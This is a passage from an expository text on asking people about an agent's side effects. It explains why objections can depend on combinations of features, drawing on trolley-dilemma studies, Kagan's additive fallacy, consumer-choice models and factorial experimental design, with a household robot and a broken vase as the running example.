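Someone who started from the first row and added one feature at a time would have found no effect, as with the cheap, ownerless vase. The footbridge experiment was more like starting from the intact heirloom, because intention was already present. Adding personal force therefore changed the ratings and seemed to matter on its own.

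The interaction was statistically significant (p = .006) but small. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings left over after the other effects in the analysis (partial eta squared = .02). One could also dispute which cases have which features. Joe needs to push the person aside in the last case but doesn't need the person to die. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that someone could say the same of the original footbridge case, where Joe needs only the victim's body in the trolley's path.

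They then reanalysed earlier ratings of 19 other dilemmas, in which higher numbers meant more permissible.

| | Harm not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 |

If the effects of the two features added up, the average rating for both together would be 3.58 + 4.53 − 4.25 = 3.86. The actual average was 2.92, which is 0.94 lower. But even without personal force, intention lowered the average from 4.25 to 3.58 (p = .02), so in these dilemmas the combination made an existing objection stronger. Asking about one feature at a time could reveal that objection, but an agent that relied on the answers would set the penalty for the combination too low.

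### Testing the combination in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, using partly different dilemmas. They grouped the countries into three cultural clusters. When the harm was intended, personal force lowered ratings in all three.

To test for the interaction, they calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a model with an interaction than one without. They called the evidence strong only when the value was above 10. The table gives their main results for the trolley cases, with ratings from 1 to 9.

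| Cluster | People | Extra drop in rating from the combination | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 2,971 | 1.23 | about 150 billion |
| Southern | 690 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| Eastern | 323 | none (a rise of 0.11) | 0.6 |

These samples are much smaller than the total because Bago and colleagues excluded about 81% of participants from the main analysis, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 people per cluster, and only the Western cluster reached that number. The Southern and Eastern results are therefore inconclusive and don't show that the interaction is absent. The Southern evidence became strong when the researchers kept people who knew the dilemmas, and the Eastern evidence also became strong when they excluded nobody.

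In the speedboat version, the interaction appeared clearly only in the Western cluster, where the extra drop was 0.64, about half as large as in the trolley cases. Bago and colleagues could not tell whether the weaker result came from a difference between the stories or from something in the experiment, such as the order of the questions. Either way, a combination found in one setting may not matter equally in another. A pilot survey of a few dozen people could also easily miss an interaction of this size.

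Both sets of experiments concern deaths, and people may judge broken property differently. The dilemmas also ask people to weigh a harm against the lives it saves. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* points out that personal force could strengthen people's reluctance to harm, weaken their wish to save lives, or do both, and the verdict would look the same. Similarly, if a question about a broken vase also mentions how much time the robot saved, the answer will combine how much people object to the damage with how much they value the time saved.

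### From a group's answers to one person's rule

Each person in Greene and colleagues' experiments judged a single case from the set, so the results don't reveal anyone's complete rule. A group's answers can still show that some of its members have combined objections.

Suppose a survey covers two features, a and b, and everyone's rule is monotone. Then each person follows one of six rules: never object, always object, object to a, object to b, object only to both together, or object to either. The researchers divide people at random into four groups and show each group one case. Let p₀ be the share who object when neither feature is present, p(a) and p(b) the shares who object to one feature alone, and p(ab) the share who object to both. Apart from chance differences between the groups,

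p(ab) − p(a) − p(b) + p₀ = (share who object only to both) − (share who object to either).

The contributions from the other four kinds of people cancel out. For example, someone who objects to a adds 1 to both p(ab) and p(a), which have opposite signs.

In an invented survey about a smashed vase, 5% of people object if the vase is cheap and ownerless, 20% if it is valuable but ownerless, 30% if it is cheap but owned, and 85% if it is both valuable and owned. The difference is 85 − 20 − 30 + 5 = 40, so at least 40% of people object only to the combination. The figure could be as high as 55%, because up to 15% might object to either feature on its own. A result of zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody objects only to the combination, or that the people who do are matched by an equal number who object to either feature on its own.

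Social scientists call this design a factorial vignette study, because it varies several details of a short written case together. Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum have used it to study privacy, where Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a reason to expect combined objections. According to the theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends jointly on what the information is, who is involved and the terms on which they share it. A patient may be happy for a doctor to see test results and for an employer to see a timesheet, but object if the employer sees the test results. An agent that handles personal data should therefore ask about the information and its recipient together.

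### Kagan's argument against adding up

Moral philosophers often change one feature at a time too. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who lets his cousin drown for the same reason. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

Shelly Kagan criticized this kind of inference in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). It assumes that if a feature makes a difference in one case, it must make a difference in every case. That would be true if the wrongness of an act were a sum,

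W = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

because adding the first feature would always add w₁, whatever the value of x₂. But suppose W = x₁ × x₂. Adding the first feature then makes no difference unless the second is present. Kagan asked why anyone should expect moral features to combine by addition and not in some other way. He used self-defence as an example. The difference between killing and letting die may matter in many situations but not when the person who dies is an attacker.

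A defender of addition can reply that we have described the features too crudely. The feature that counts against an act might be "killing someone who is not an attacker", and this could count equally wherever it appears. Killing an attacker in self-defence would then be no exception, because it would lack that feature.

This reply can always preserve the sum, because any rule about yes-or-no features can be written as a sum if each conjunction may have its own term. For example, "broken × valuable × owned" is a sum with one term. But three features allow seven such terms, and ten features allow 1,023. Comparing cases that differ in one simple feature doesn't reveal which of these terms belong in the sum. The reply may succeed as a defence of an additive moral theory, but an agent that doesn't yet know the right terms still has to find out which combinations matter.

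A comparison that does change the verdict is more useful. If someone objects to smashing an owned vase but not an otherwise identical ownerless one, ownership matters in at least that setting. Kagan's argument is consistent with this conclusion. It only rules out inferring that ownership matters everywhere, or that a feature with no effect in one setting has no effect elsewhere.

### Features that matter only sometimes

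The reasons people give for their judgments can reveal a combination of features that matters before anyone tests for it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. The participants discussed which facts about patients were relevant, then chose between the patients in three pairs. The descriptions covered six features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and years of life the transplant would add.

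Two participants thought dependents should count only if the dependents were young, or if the patient was young, which they took as a sign that the dependents were too. Neither "has dependents" nor "young" would be enough alone. Another participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the two patients were otherwise similar.

Some participants also described exceptions. Some people counted a history of smoking or drinking against a patient, while others first wanted to know whether the patient had sought treatment. Obesity could also count against a patient, but one participant was wary of using it if poverty might be the cause, and another was wary if the cause might be a medical or genetic condition.

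Half the participants used cut-offs or otherwise changed the scale of a feature. For example, some gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A straight line can't represent a cut-off, and Keswani and colleagues count cut-offs as evidence against linear models. But a cut-off alone doesn't make an objection a combined one, because a designer can replace "years waited" with the yes-or-no feature "has waited at least five years" and ask about that feature alone.

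Interviews with 20 people can't establish how common combined objections are, but they do suggest an easy check, which is to ask why a feature matters and whether the reason would still apply if something else changed. If dependents matter because a child might lose a parent, the dependents' age is already part of the reason. If a person minds a broken vase because "it was my grandmother's", the reason involves ownership and sentimental value, and the designer should include both in later questions.

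Asking people directly whether their objections combine would probably work less well. Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how someone might decide, and many said that assigning weights to features and adding them up was closest to what they did. They could say which features were more important but couldn't give exact weights. Some awarded points to each patient. But a person can sincerely describe their judgments as a weighted sum and still ignore one feature unless another is present. Four participants also changed their minds about something during the interview, so a designer should not treat a first explanation as final.

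### Why additive models often predict well

A model that only adds up features often predicts people's judgments reasonably well, although it should predict them badly if combinations matter. *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2005) compares an additive model with models of consumers who accept a product if it is satisfactory in at least a certain number of ways.

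The data came from 175 shoppers, who each looked at descriptions of 32 household batteries and said which they would consider buying. The batteries differed in price, brand, expected life and whether they had a charge meter, rapid recharging or an environmental safety feature. Brand turned out not to matter, which left five attributes.

In one model, shoppers consider a battery if at least one of its five attributes is satisfactory. They reject it only when all five are unsatisfactory, so the objection is a conjunction of size five. In another model, shoppers require at least two satisfactory attributes, so any four unsatisfactory ones are enough for rejection. Both models allow for uncertainty about what counts as satisfactory.

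Jedidi and Kohli fitted each model to 26 of a person's answers and predicted the other six. The additive model was right 89% of the time, and the two conjunctive models 90%. Predicting that everyone would consider every battery would have been right 82% of the time. Jedidi and Kohli had expected the additive model to do well, and they recommend the conjunctive models for understanding how people decide, not for better predictions.

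This is evidence that adding up features can be good enough for forecasting, but it doesn't show that objections rarely depend on combinations, partly because overall accuracy gives little weight to rare objections. Always predicting "no objection" misses the one case in eight where the vase rule objects, but it is right in the other seven. If every combination of features is equally common, this useless prediction becomes more accurate as the conjunction gets larger.

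A sum can also pick up part of a conjunction. For the eight vase cases, the best-fitting sum (the one with the smallest squared error) is

−¼ + ¼ broken + ¼ valuable + ¼ owned.

The fitted additive model gives ½ for the objectionable case and ¼ or less for all the others, so a cut-off between those values reproduces every verdict. Its weights are positive because the data include the case with all three features. Questions that change only one feature of the harmless starting case never test that combination. An additive model fitted to many combinations can therefore predict a person's objection even when one-feature questions to the same person miss it.

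When a rule is a single conjunction of k features, the best sum of separate feature effects explains k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variation in verdicts across the full set of cases.

| Size of the conjunction | Cases where "never object" is right | Variation the best sum explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 88% | 43% |
| 4 | 94% | 27% |
| 5 | 97% | 16% |

The same caution applies to experiments in which each feature has an effect on average. *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014) found average effects for personal force, intention, whether the victim would have died anyway and whether the person deciding would benefit. Each feature could have an average effect because it matters in every combination or because it matters a great deal in a few.

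The battery study also could not fully separate the effects of single attributes from interactions. People judged 32 of the 192 possible batteries, chosen by a plan that confounded the two. The additive model could therefore have attributed some interaction effects to single attributes. The batteries used to test its predictions came from the same plan, so the test would not have revealed this.

Models that predict equally well on average can also disagree about a particular change. In a second study, 297 people chose between personal computers. Jedidi and Kohli's model predicted their choices with an average error of .015, and a more conventional choice model had an average error of .016. But the conventional model predicted that if one brand cut its price from high to low, the chance of someone choosing it would rise by .28, while Jedidi and Kohli's model predicted a rise of .14. The models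 also differ in how they treat people who choose nothing, so this disagreement isn't purely about conjunctions, and Jedidi and Kohli could not say which forecast was more accurate. A model's average error over many cases is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent can safely do one particular thing to one particular vase.

### How many features to expect

Experimenters have long relied on interactions being less important than the effects of single factors, and they usually expect effects to get smaller still as more factors interact. They also expect interactions mainly among factors that have effects of their own. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) measured these kinds of patterns in 113 data sets from published experiments.

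Such regularities carry over poorly to yes-or-no objections. A standard analysis of all eight vase cases gives seven effects: three for single features, three for pairs and one for the full combination. All seven are exactly ¼. Interactions among more features are usually expected to have smaller effects, but they don't here because the objection depends entirely on a combination of three features.

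The expectation that interacting factors also have their own effects holds here only because this analysis averages each feature's effect over every setting of the others. A one-feature question measures the effect in just one setting. A designer who dropped "valuable" after hearing "no change" about a worthless, ownerless vase would be applying the experimenters' rule about average effects to a result from a single setting.

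Software failures are a closer comparison, because a program may crash only when several settings have particular values, just as a person may object only when several features are present. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused failures in a variety of domains. *Our Research Program*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that all or nearly all failures across thousands of failure reports involved six variables or fewer.

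Pairs account for many of these failures, but estimates of the share vary widely. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* mentions studies in which testing every pair of settings could have found between 50% and 97% of faults.

These figures make it reasonable to start with small combinations, but human objections could depend on larger ones. Failure reports cover only failures that somebody has already triggered, so they probably undercount those that need an unusual combination. The number of features in a combination also depends on how the designer defines them. "Broken", "valuable" and "owned" are three features, but a designer who used "heirloom" to mean something valuable and owned would count two, "broken" and "heirloom". Programmers choose their own variables, and there is no reason to expect the features in a robot's model to divide up the world in a similar way.

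Even within software, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) warned that testers can never know in advance how many conditions must combine to trigger a fault. They suggested collecting records of real failures for each type of application. A designer could do the same with complaints about deployed agents, recording which features had to be present before anyone objected. The designer might find that complaints about household robots depend on fewer features at once than complaints about software that handles medical records.

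Until such records exist, written rules are a rough guide to how many features a combined objection might depend on. The basic offence in the *Criminal Damage Act 1971* has about four conditions, counting the lack of a lawful excuse, and Meta's rule for software agents has three. A designer with no better evidence should therefore plan to test combinations of three or four features where the budget allows, because testing only pairs would miss both rules when the starting case has none of the features they require.

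## Preparing the questions: features, starting case and form of answer

The designer starts by listing the features that the questions can combine, because if the list leaves out something people care about, no combination of the other features will reveal it. The designer then chooses values for each feature, a starting case and a form of answer.

### Listing the features

Suppose an owner's rule for objecting is "broken AND valuable AND owned AND NOT consent", but the designer never thought to include consent as a feature. On ten occasions the robot asks about smashing somebody's valuable vase. On three of them, the owner had already told it to clear the shelf and not to worry about breakages. The robot receives seven objections and three answers of "fine" to what it has recorded as the same case.

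The owner has been perfectly consistent. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that influences people's answers but is missing from what the learner sees. Let a stand for the listed features and z for the hidden ones. The owner's verdict f(a, z) is 1 for "object" and 0 for "fine", and depends on both, but the robot sees only an average over z:

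P(object | a) = Σ P(z) f(a, z) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A robot that treats the three odd answers as mistakes will penalize breakages the owner has agreed to. The same problem arises when several people answer and the robot doesn't record who gave each answer, because the person's identity is then also hidden context.

Repeating a question helps the designer tell a missing feature from a careless answer. If the owner changes the verdict on the same incident, the answers contain errors. If each verdict is stable but incidents with the same listed features get different verdicts, the list is probably incomplete. The designer can then show the owner two of those incidents together and ask how they differ.

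Some omissions leave no such trace. If the owner never happens to consent while the robot is asking, all ten answers will be "object", and the robot will later refuse to break a vase the owner wants gone. An omitted feature can also correlate with a listed one. Someone who minds all unauthorized breakage, but has only authorized breaking cheap things, will seem to care about value.

Complaints and people's own explanations are good sources of candidate features, and a language model can help collect them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about their preferences, including when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Participants reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. A few interviews like this before the list is final take little effort compared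 with the effort wasted on a question set built on the wrong features.

### Choosing values and ruling out impossible cases

"Valuable" might mean £50 to one person and £5,000 to another, so a question should give a price. If the designer uses two prices, such as £5 and £500, one should be clearly below the person's threshold and the other clearly above it. Any value at which a feature might stop mattering, such as a stove being completely off, should also be included deliberately. Extra values add many cases, since using three prices instead of two increases the total by half.

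Some combinations of features can't occur. For example, a vase that nobody owns can't have a consenting owner. If the designer asks about that combination anyway, the person has to change the description to make sense of it, perhaps by imagining a previous owner, and will then be judging a different vase from the one described.

Leaving impossible cases out has a cost of its own. In a balanced set, each value of one feature appears equally often with each value of another, which is what allows an analyst to separate their effects. These are the combinations of ownership and consent for a fine vase that the robot has smashed:

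| Owned | Consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | fine |
| yes | no | object |
| yes | yes | fine |
| no | yes | impossible |

The usual calculation of an interaction needs all four verdicts, and here one doesn't exist. In the three remaining cases, consent appears only alongside ownership, so the two features have a correlation of ½. Comparing averages is then misleading, because the person objects to half of the owned cases and none of the unowned ones, which makes ownership look half as important as it is when nobody has consented.

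The designer can avoid this by testing ownership only where there is no consent, and consent only where there is an owner. The designer can also merge the two into a single feature with the values "nobody's", "owned" and "owned, with consent". The merged feature can be balanced against all the others, but it is no longer simply present or absent, so the results on adding and removing features don't apply to it directly. Either way, the designer should rule out impossible combinations before building the set, because deleting a row from a finished balanced set also removes that row's values for every other feature, which unbalances those features too.

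### Choosing the starting case

The objections that a one-feature question can reveal depend on its starting case. A harmless case is easy to find and quick to judge, but it reveals only objections to single features. A typical case, such as the room as the robot finds it, produces verdicts about things the robot is likely to do, but it leaves the features already in the room unexamined.

Starting with an objectionable case usually reveals the most, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the person to describe something they would mind. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) reviews market research methods for finding out which products shoppers will consider buying. One commercial method instead starts with a product the shopper would consider and shows variations on it, three to five at a time. If the shopper always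 rejects some feature, a cartoon interviewer asks the shopper to confirm that it is ruled out.

The method starts from an acceptable product because shoppers consider only a small fraction of what is on sale, so an acceptance is more informative than a rejection. With side effects, objections are usually rarer, so an objection is more informative. Suppose the agent knows that someone objects only when a particular combination of one or more features is present, but doesn't know which of the 1,023 possible combinations of ten features it is. If the agent asks about a case with just two of the features and the person objects, only three possibilities remain, namely the first feature, the second, or both together. If the person doesn't object, those three are eliminated and 1,020 remain.

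A person can often supply an objectionable case straight away, whereas an agent picking cases blindly would take a long time to find one. The designer should then ask for a separate case that is bad for a different reason, so that neither reason hides the other.

### Stating what stays the same

People asked to judge a case about a smashed vase imagine a whole scene. If the question doesn't say who owned the vase or where the pieces fell, they will fill in those details themselves, and two people may judge different cases.

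Greene and colleagues had this problem in their trolley experiments, where a participant might doubt that a body could stop a trolley. They use the term "unconscious realism" for people replacing a story's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones without noticing. In a note in the standard footbridge story, they ruled out the obvious alternatives by explaining that Joe was too light to stop the trolley by jumping himself and that there was no time to take off the other man's heavy backpack. They also asked participants to suspend disbelief and, after the verdict, excluded the 31 participants, out of 664, who said they couldn't or wouldn't.

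After giving a verdict, each participant estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely Joe's action really was to turn out as described, worse, or better. People who expected worse results rated the action as less acceptable (p = .02), even though the story included the outcome. Expectations also affected ratings in the experiment that varied intention and personal force together. Asking people to suspend disbelief clearly hadn't been enough. Greene and colleagues included the estimates in their statistical analysis so that they wouldn't mistake differences in expectations for differences between the cases. The three estimates are probably correlated, so the analysis could correct for their joint effect but couldn't separate their individual effects.

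A question about a vase can follow the same pattern:

> The vase belonged to your neighbour, who had said nothing about it. The robot could not have gone round it. It has swept up the pieces, and nobody is hurt.

After the verdict, the designer asks the person how likely it is that somebody would have been cut. A high estimate suggests that the person was objecting to the danger rather than the loss of the vase. Greene and colleagues' correction needs a large group of people, but with a single owner the designer can reword the question and ask again.

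A question shouldn't spell out too much. Long descriptions are tiring, and saying that the neighbour hadn't consented may hint that consent ought to matter. Details that are the same in every question can go into one description at the start.

### Choosing the form of answer

A "fine" or "object" answer is quick to give and is all that a rule made of conjunctions needs, but it doesn't show how much the person minds. Anand and Saisubramanian's agent records a plain disapproval as a severe side effect, and records a mild one only if the person says so. A rating captures severity directly, although the choice of scale can create or hide an interaction between features. Greene and colleagues asked for both a yes-or-no verdict and a rating.

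Whether people have to judge every case affects how many they accept. Hauser and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who marked only the products they would consider ended up with fewer acceptable products than people who marked only the ones they rejected. People who judged every product came in between. A robot that says "tick anything you'd mind" will therefore probably get more permissions than one that says "tick anything I may do". If people give a verdict on each case, the robot doesn't have to interpret blanks.

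Comparisons are easy to answer but work badly when most cases are unobjectionable. In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, a person comparing two actions that are both safe, or both unsafe, picks one at random, and the agent marks that action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. The eight vases considered earlier make 28 pairs, and both cases are harmless in 21 of them, so the same procedure would mark a harmless case as unacceptable in three quarters of the comparisons. Offering "both fine" and "both objectionable" as answers solves this. A single "equal" button would not, because the agent couldn't tell which the person meant.

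The agent can also ask why a person prefers one option to another. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had a simulated car show people two ways of driving and ask which they preferred, then which feature was most responsible for their choice. Ten people taught the car with 20 questions that asked for this feature and 20 plain comparisons. In later tests, they chose the driving learned from the questions that asked for a feature 74% of the time.

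The car assumes that its reward is a weighted sum, and that a person names feature f with a probability proportional to

exp(β θ_f |Δ_f|),

where θ_f is the weight of the feature, Δ_f is how much the two options differ in it, and β is how reliably the person answers. Now compare an intact vase from the rubbish heap with somebody's fine vase in pieces. The second is worse because it is broken, valuable and owned, but the person can name only one of these, and the robot will give that one the credit. Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know", which improved learning in simulation. In their model people say this when all the features contribute about equally. If the three vase features were the only ones, "I don't know" would be the natural answer, and the robot would throw away the news that all three were responsible.

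Their method also favoured pairs of options that differed in only a few features, which made the reason easier to name. This is a drawback for someone looking for combined objections, because it brings the comparison closer to a one-feature question.

Asking "on what?" after a person answers "it depends" lets them name several features at once, or one that isn't on the list. Li and colleagues expected open-ended questions to draw out the broadest information, but at the risk of being too broad or too hard to answer. Somebody also has to translate the reply into features. A designer can reduce the effort by offering "fine", "object" and "it depends" for every case, and asking the open question only when the person chooses "it depends".

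### Asking for the rule itself

The easiest approach is to ask people for their rule directly, without showing them cases. Product surveys have long asked respondents to list the features they find unacceptable. Hauser and colleagues report mixed success, with people naming a feature as unacceptable and then choosing products that had it.

They describe a study by Ding, Hauser and others that got better results from a more natural task, called unstructured direct elicitation. Respondents wrote an e-mail to a friend who would buy a mobile phone for them, and had an incentive to answer truthfully. The researchers also gathered judgments of individual phones and inferred rules from those. Three weeks later, respondents judged another 32 phones. The rules from the e-mails predicted these judgments as well as the inferred rules did, with no significant difference. Written answers also work for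 long lists of features. Respondents could easily answer such questions about one very complex category, for which a balanced set would have needed more than 13,000 products.

This is encouraging, but the e-mails may have been an easy test. One respondent in Hong Kong set a budget of about $2,000, disliked pink phones and wanted a camera of at least one megapixel. If these are strict requirements, a phone that fails any one of them is rejected, so each objection depends on a single feature. The fact that someone can write such a list doesn't show that they could also write "pink is fine, and expensive is fine, but not both".

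People can sometimes state rules of that kind. In another study in the review, respondents sorted 50 cars in silence and 50 more while thinking aloud, then explained how they had decided. They described rules of the form "a hybrid that seats five, or a sporty car that handles well". Someone with this rule rejects a car that is neither a hybrid nor sporty, but might accept a sporty car that isn't a hybrid. This is a combined objection of size two. However, the respondents had just judged 100 cars, which may have helped them notice how they were deciding.

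Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know their own methods of choosing. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to the choices. The standardized coefficient linking report to model was between 0.52 and 0.74 for the importance of attributes, but only 0.22 to 0.27 for the use of shortcuts.

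So people seem to know which features matter to them better than they know how they combine those features, which is what a combined objection depends on. The shortcuts weren't conjunctions, and choosing a film is very different from objecting to damage, so the gap could be larger or smaller for side effects. Li and colleagues also found that people's answers to a language model's questions often predicted their later judgments better than a paragraph they had written unaided, which favours a conversation over a one-off statement.

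A stated rule is still a good first guess. If it names a conjunction of k features, the designer can check it with k + 1 questions, one about the complete conjunction and one about each version with a single feature missing. An objection to one of the incomplete versions means the rule was too narrow. The designer can then add the features that the rule doesn't mention, one at a time, to test for exceptions the person forgot.

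### A preparation sheet for a household robot

A robot dusts the shelves in a family home and sometimes has to decide whether to risk knocking a vase off. One of the parents answers its questions. The designer has chosen six features.

| Feature | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | intact | in pieces |
| Valuable | £5 to replace | £500 to replace |
| Owned | put out as rubbish | belongs to the grandmother |
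| Consent | the grandmother has said nothing | she has said the robot may break it |
| Shards in a walkway | no pieces in the hall | pieces in the hall |
| Toddler at home | away for the week | at home |

The rest of the sheet records the other choices.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Impossible combinations | Consent without an owner; shards without a breakage. This leaves 36 of the 64 combinations. |
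| The parent's stated rule | "Don't smash anything good of Gran's, and don't leave bits where the baby walks." |
| The rule in features | (broken AND valuable AND owned) OR (broken AND shards in a walkway AND toddler at home) |
| Starting case A | The grandmother's £500 vase, in pieces. She has said nothing, the hall is clear and the toddler is away. |
| Starting case B | A £5 vase from the rubbish, in pieces in the hall, with the toddler at home. |
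| The same in every question | The robot was dusting and was not in a hurry. Nobody has been hurt so far. |
| Form of answer | Fine, object, or it depends (on what?) |
| After each verdict | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that somebody would get hurt? |

Each starting case contains only one of the two conjunctions. From case A, the robot can change each of the six features one at a time, which makes seven questions including the case itself. It uses three of the changes to test the stated rule and the other three to look for exceptions.

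In case B, the robot can ask about only four changes: the hall is clear, the toddler is away, the vase is valuable, or the vase has an owner. With the unchanged case, that makes five questions. The robot can't ask about an intact vase with its pieces in the hall, or about the consent of an owner who doesn't exist.

If the grandmother's consent removes the objection in case A, the robot might conclude that consent removes every objection. So it should also ask about the case with all six features present, where she has agreed to lose the vase but the pieces are lying where the toddler walks. That brings the total to 13 questions, out of 36 possible cases.

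## Asking about every combination, or a chosen part of them

The 13 questions on the preparation sheet test a rule that the parent had already stated. A designer who has no stated rule, or doesn't trust the one given, can instead choose a set of cases in advance that combines the features systematically.

The case for asking about combinations of features goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. In 1926 he called the common advice to ask nature one question at a time "wholly mistaken" and suggested that nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire".

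*Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) describes how the bearing manufacturer SKF gained from following Fisher. SKF wanted to know whether a cheaper cage, the part that keeps the balls apart, would shorten a bearing's life. Its engineers could make eight production runs and planned four with each cage. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them that the same eight runs could also test two other factors, the heat treatment of the inner ring and the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove fits the balls). They ran every combination of the three factors. The cage made little difference, so Box averaged over the two cages to get these relative lifetimes.

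| | Standard osculation | Modified osculation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| Modified heat treatment | 21 | 106 |

Changing one factor at a time would have shown gains of 5 and 3, which predict a lifetime of 26 for both changes together. The actual lifetime was 106, which Box describes as a fivefold improvement. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades without discovering this, and Box says this was probably because most engineers had only ever changed one factor at a time.

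The two extra factors need no extra runs because each run contributes to several comparisons. Gunter (2018), in *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility*, shows this with an invented laboratory that has eight runs to test whether the batch of a reagent or the temperature affects its results, with and without a certain molecule. If the laboratory changes one factor at a time, only two pairs of runs compare the batches, both at the normal temperature. If it uses the eight runs to test every combination of two batches and two temperatures, with and without the molecule, four pairs compare the batches, two at each temperature, so the comparisons hold over a wider range of conditions.

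### All eight vases

A full factorial set contains every combination of the feature values. For the vase rule, "object if broken AND valuable AND owned", this is the earlier table of eight cases. The person objects to one of the four broken vases and none of the four intact ones, so breakage raises the objection rate from 0 to 0.25. Value and ownership each have the same effect.

Experimenters usually code a feature as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. With B, V and O for broken, valuable and owned, the rule becomes

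verdict = (1 + B)(1 + V)(1 + O) / 8.

Each bracket is 2 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, so the verdict is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out gives

verdict = ⅛ (1 + B + V + O + BV + BO + VO + BVO).

All eight coefficients are ⅛. Going from −1 to +1 is a step of two, so an effect is twice its coefficient, which gives the equal effects of ¼ mentioned earlier.

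But you can understand these answers without the coefficients. Box remarks that a well-planned experiment often analyses itself, and Hellstrand's engineers needed only to look at the eight numbers. When one person gives consistent verdicts, the full set of cases shows the rule directly, including any exceptions. However, every extra two-valued feature doubles the number of cases, so ten features need 1,024.

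### Two ways to halve the set

A fractional factorial set is a balanced selection from the full one. The eight vases divide into two balanced halves of four.

| Half | Cases | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| First | all three features; broken only; valuable only; owned only | one objection, to the case with all three |
| Second | no features; and each of the three pairs | "fine" four times |

In both halves, any two features appear in all four combinations of present and absent, once each. The second half therefore contains every pair of values but still provides no evidence of the objection.

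The first half includes the objectionable case, but the answers are easy to misread. Half of the broken vases draw an objection and none of the intact ones do, so breakage appears to have an effect of ½, twice its true average. This happens because the product BVO equals +1 in all four cases, which makes B the same as VO. No comparison within the set can separate the effect of breakage from the interaction between value and ownership, and the analyst sees only their sum, ¼ + ¼. This is called aliasing, and the effects of value and ownership are aliased in the same way. A model that adds up the three features reproduces all four verdicts exactly, so the analyst has no reason to suspect an interaction.

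In the second half, BVO is always −1, so B is the opposite of VO. The analyst sees the difference between the two effects, ¼ − ¼ = 0, and concludes that breakage doesn't matter.

The second half produces no objections, but it rules out more rules than the first. Three features allow 20 monotone rules, counting "never object" and "always object". The first half leaves eight of them, because the person's views on the three pairs are still unknown and any combination of answers is possible. After the second half only two remain, "never object" and the true rule, and a fifth question about the case with all three features would decide between them.

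### Resolution

Statisticians grade fractional sets by their resolution, the number of features in the shortest product that stays constant throughout the set. Both halves of the vase set keep BVO constant, so both have resolution III (written in Roman numerals by custom). In a set of resolution R, an effect of p features can be aliased only with effects of at least R − p features. For any R − 1 features, all their combinations appear equally often.

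| Resolution | A single feature's effect can be aliased with | A pair's effect can be aliased with | Every conjunction up to this size appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | pairs | single features | 2 |
| IV | triples | other pairs | 3 |
| V | sets of four | triples | 4 |

*Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a trial designed to test five components of a programme for people with HIV. Testing every combination would have required 32 versions of the programme, so the investigators chose 16. Their selection is resolution V, because it aliases each component's effect with a four-way interaction and each two-way interaction with a three-way interaction. They accepted this because they had no theoretical reason to expect sizeable interactions among three or more components.

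Someone asking about side effects can't count on that. Suppose a designer uses the same kind of set for five features, adding "toddler at home" and "visitors in the house" to the three in the vase rule, and includes only combinations where the product of all five is +1. The three-way term BVO is then identical to the product of the two new features. An analysis that stops at pairs will give "toddler × visitors" a coefficient of ⅛, as large as any other in the results, even though the person with the vase rule doesn't care about toddlers or visitors.

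The 16 verdicts are much more informative than this analysis of them. The set contains the cases with exactly one, three or five features present. The person objects to the case with just "broken", "valuable" and "owned" and to the case with all five features, and says "fine" to the other 14. If the rule is monotone, those answers settle 29 of the 32 possible cases. The remaining three cases each have four features present and lack one of "broken", "valuable" and "owned". Aliasing limits what averages can separate, but a designer can often get past it by reading the verdicts one by one and assuming a monotone rule.

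### Random vignettes for many people

A designer may want to know what the public objects to, not just what one owner objects to. Respondents can't each judge a thousand cases, but a survey can divide the cases among them. In a randomised vignette study, a computer randomly chooses the features of each short description, and each respondent judges a few of the descriptions.

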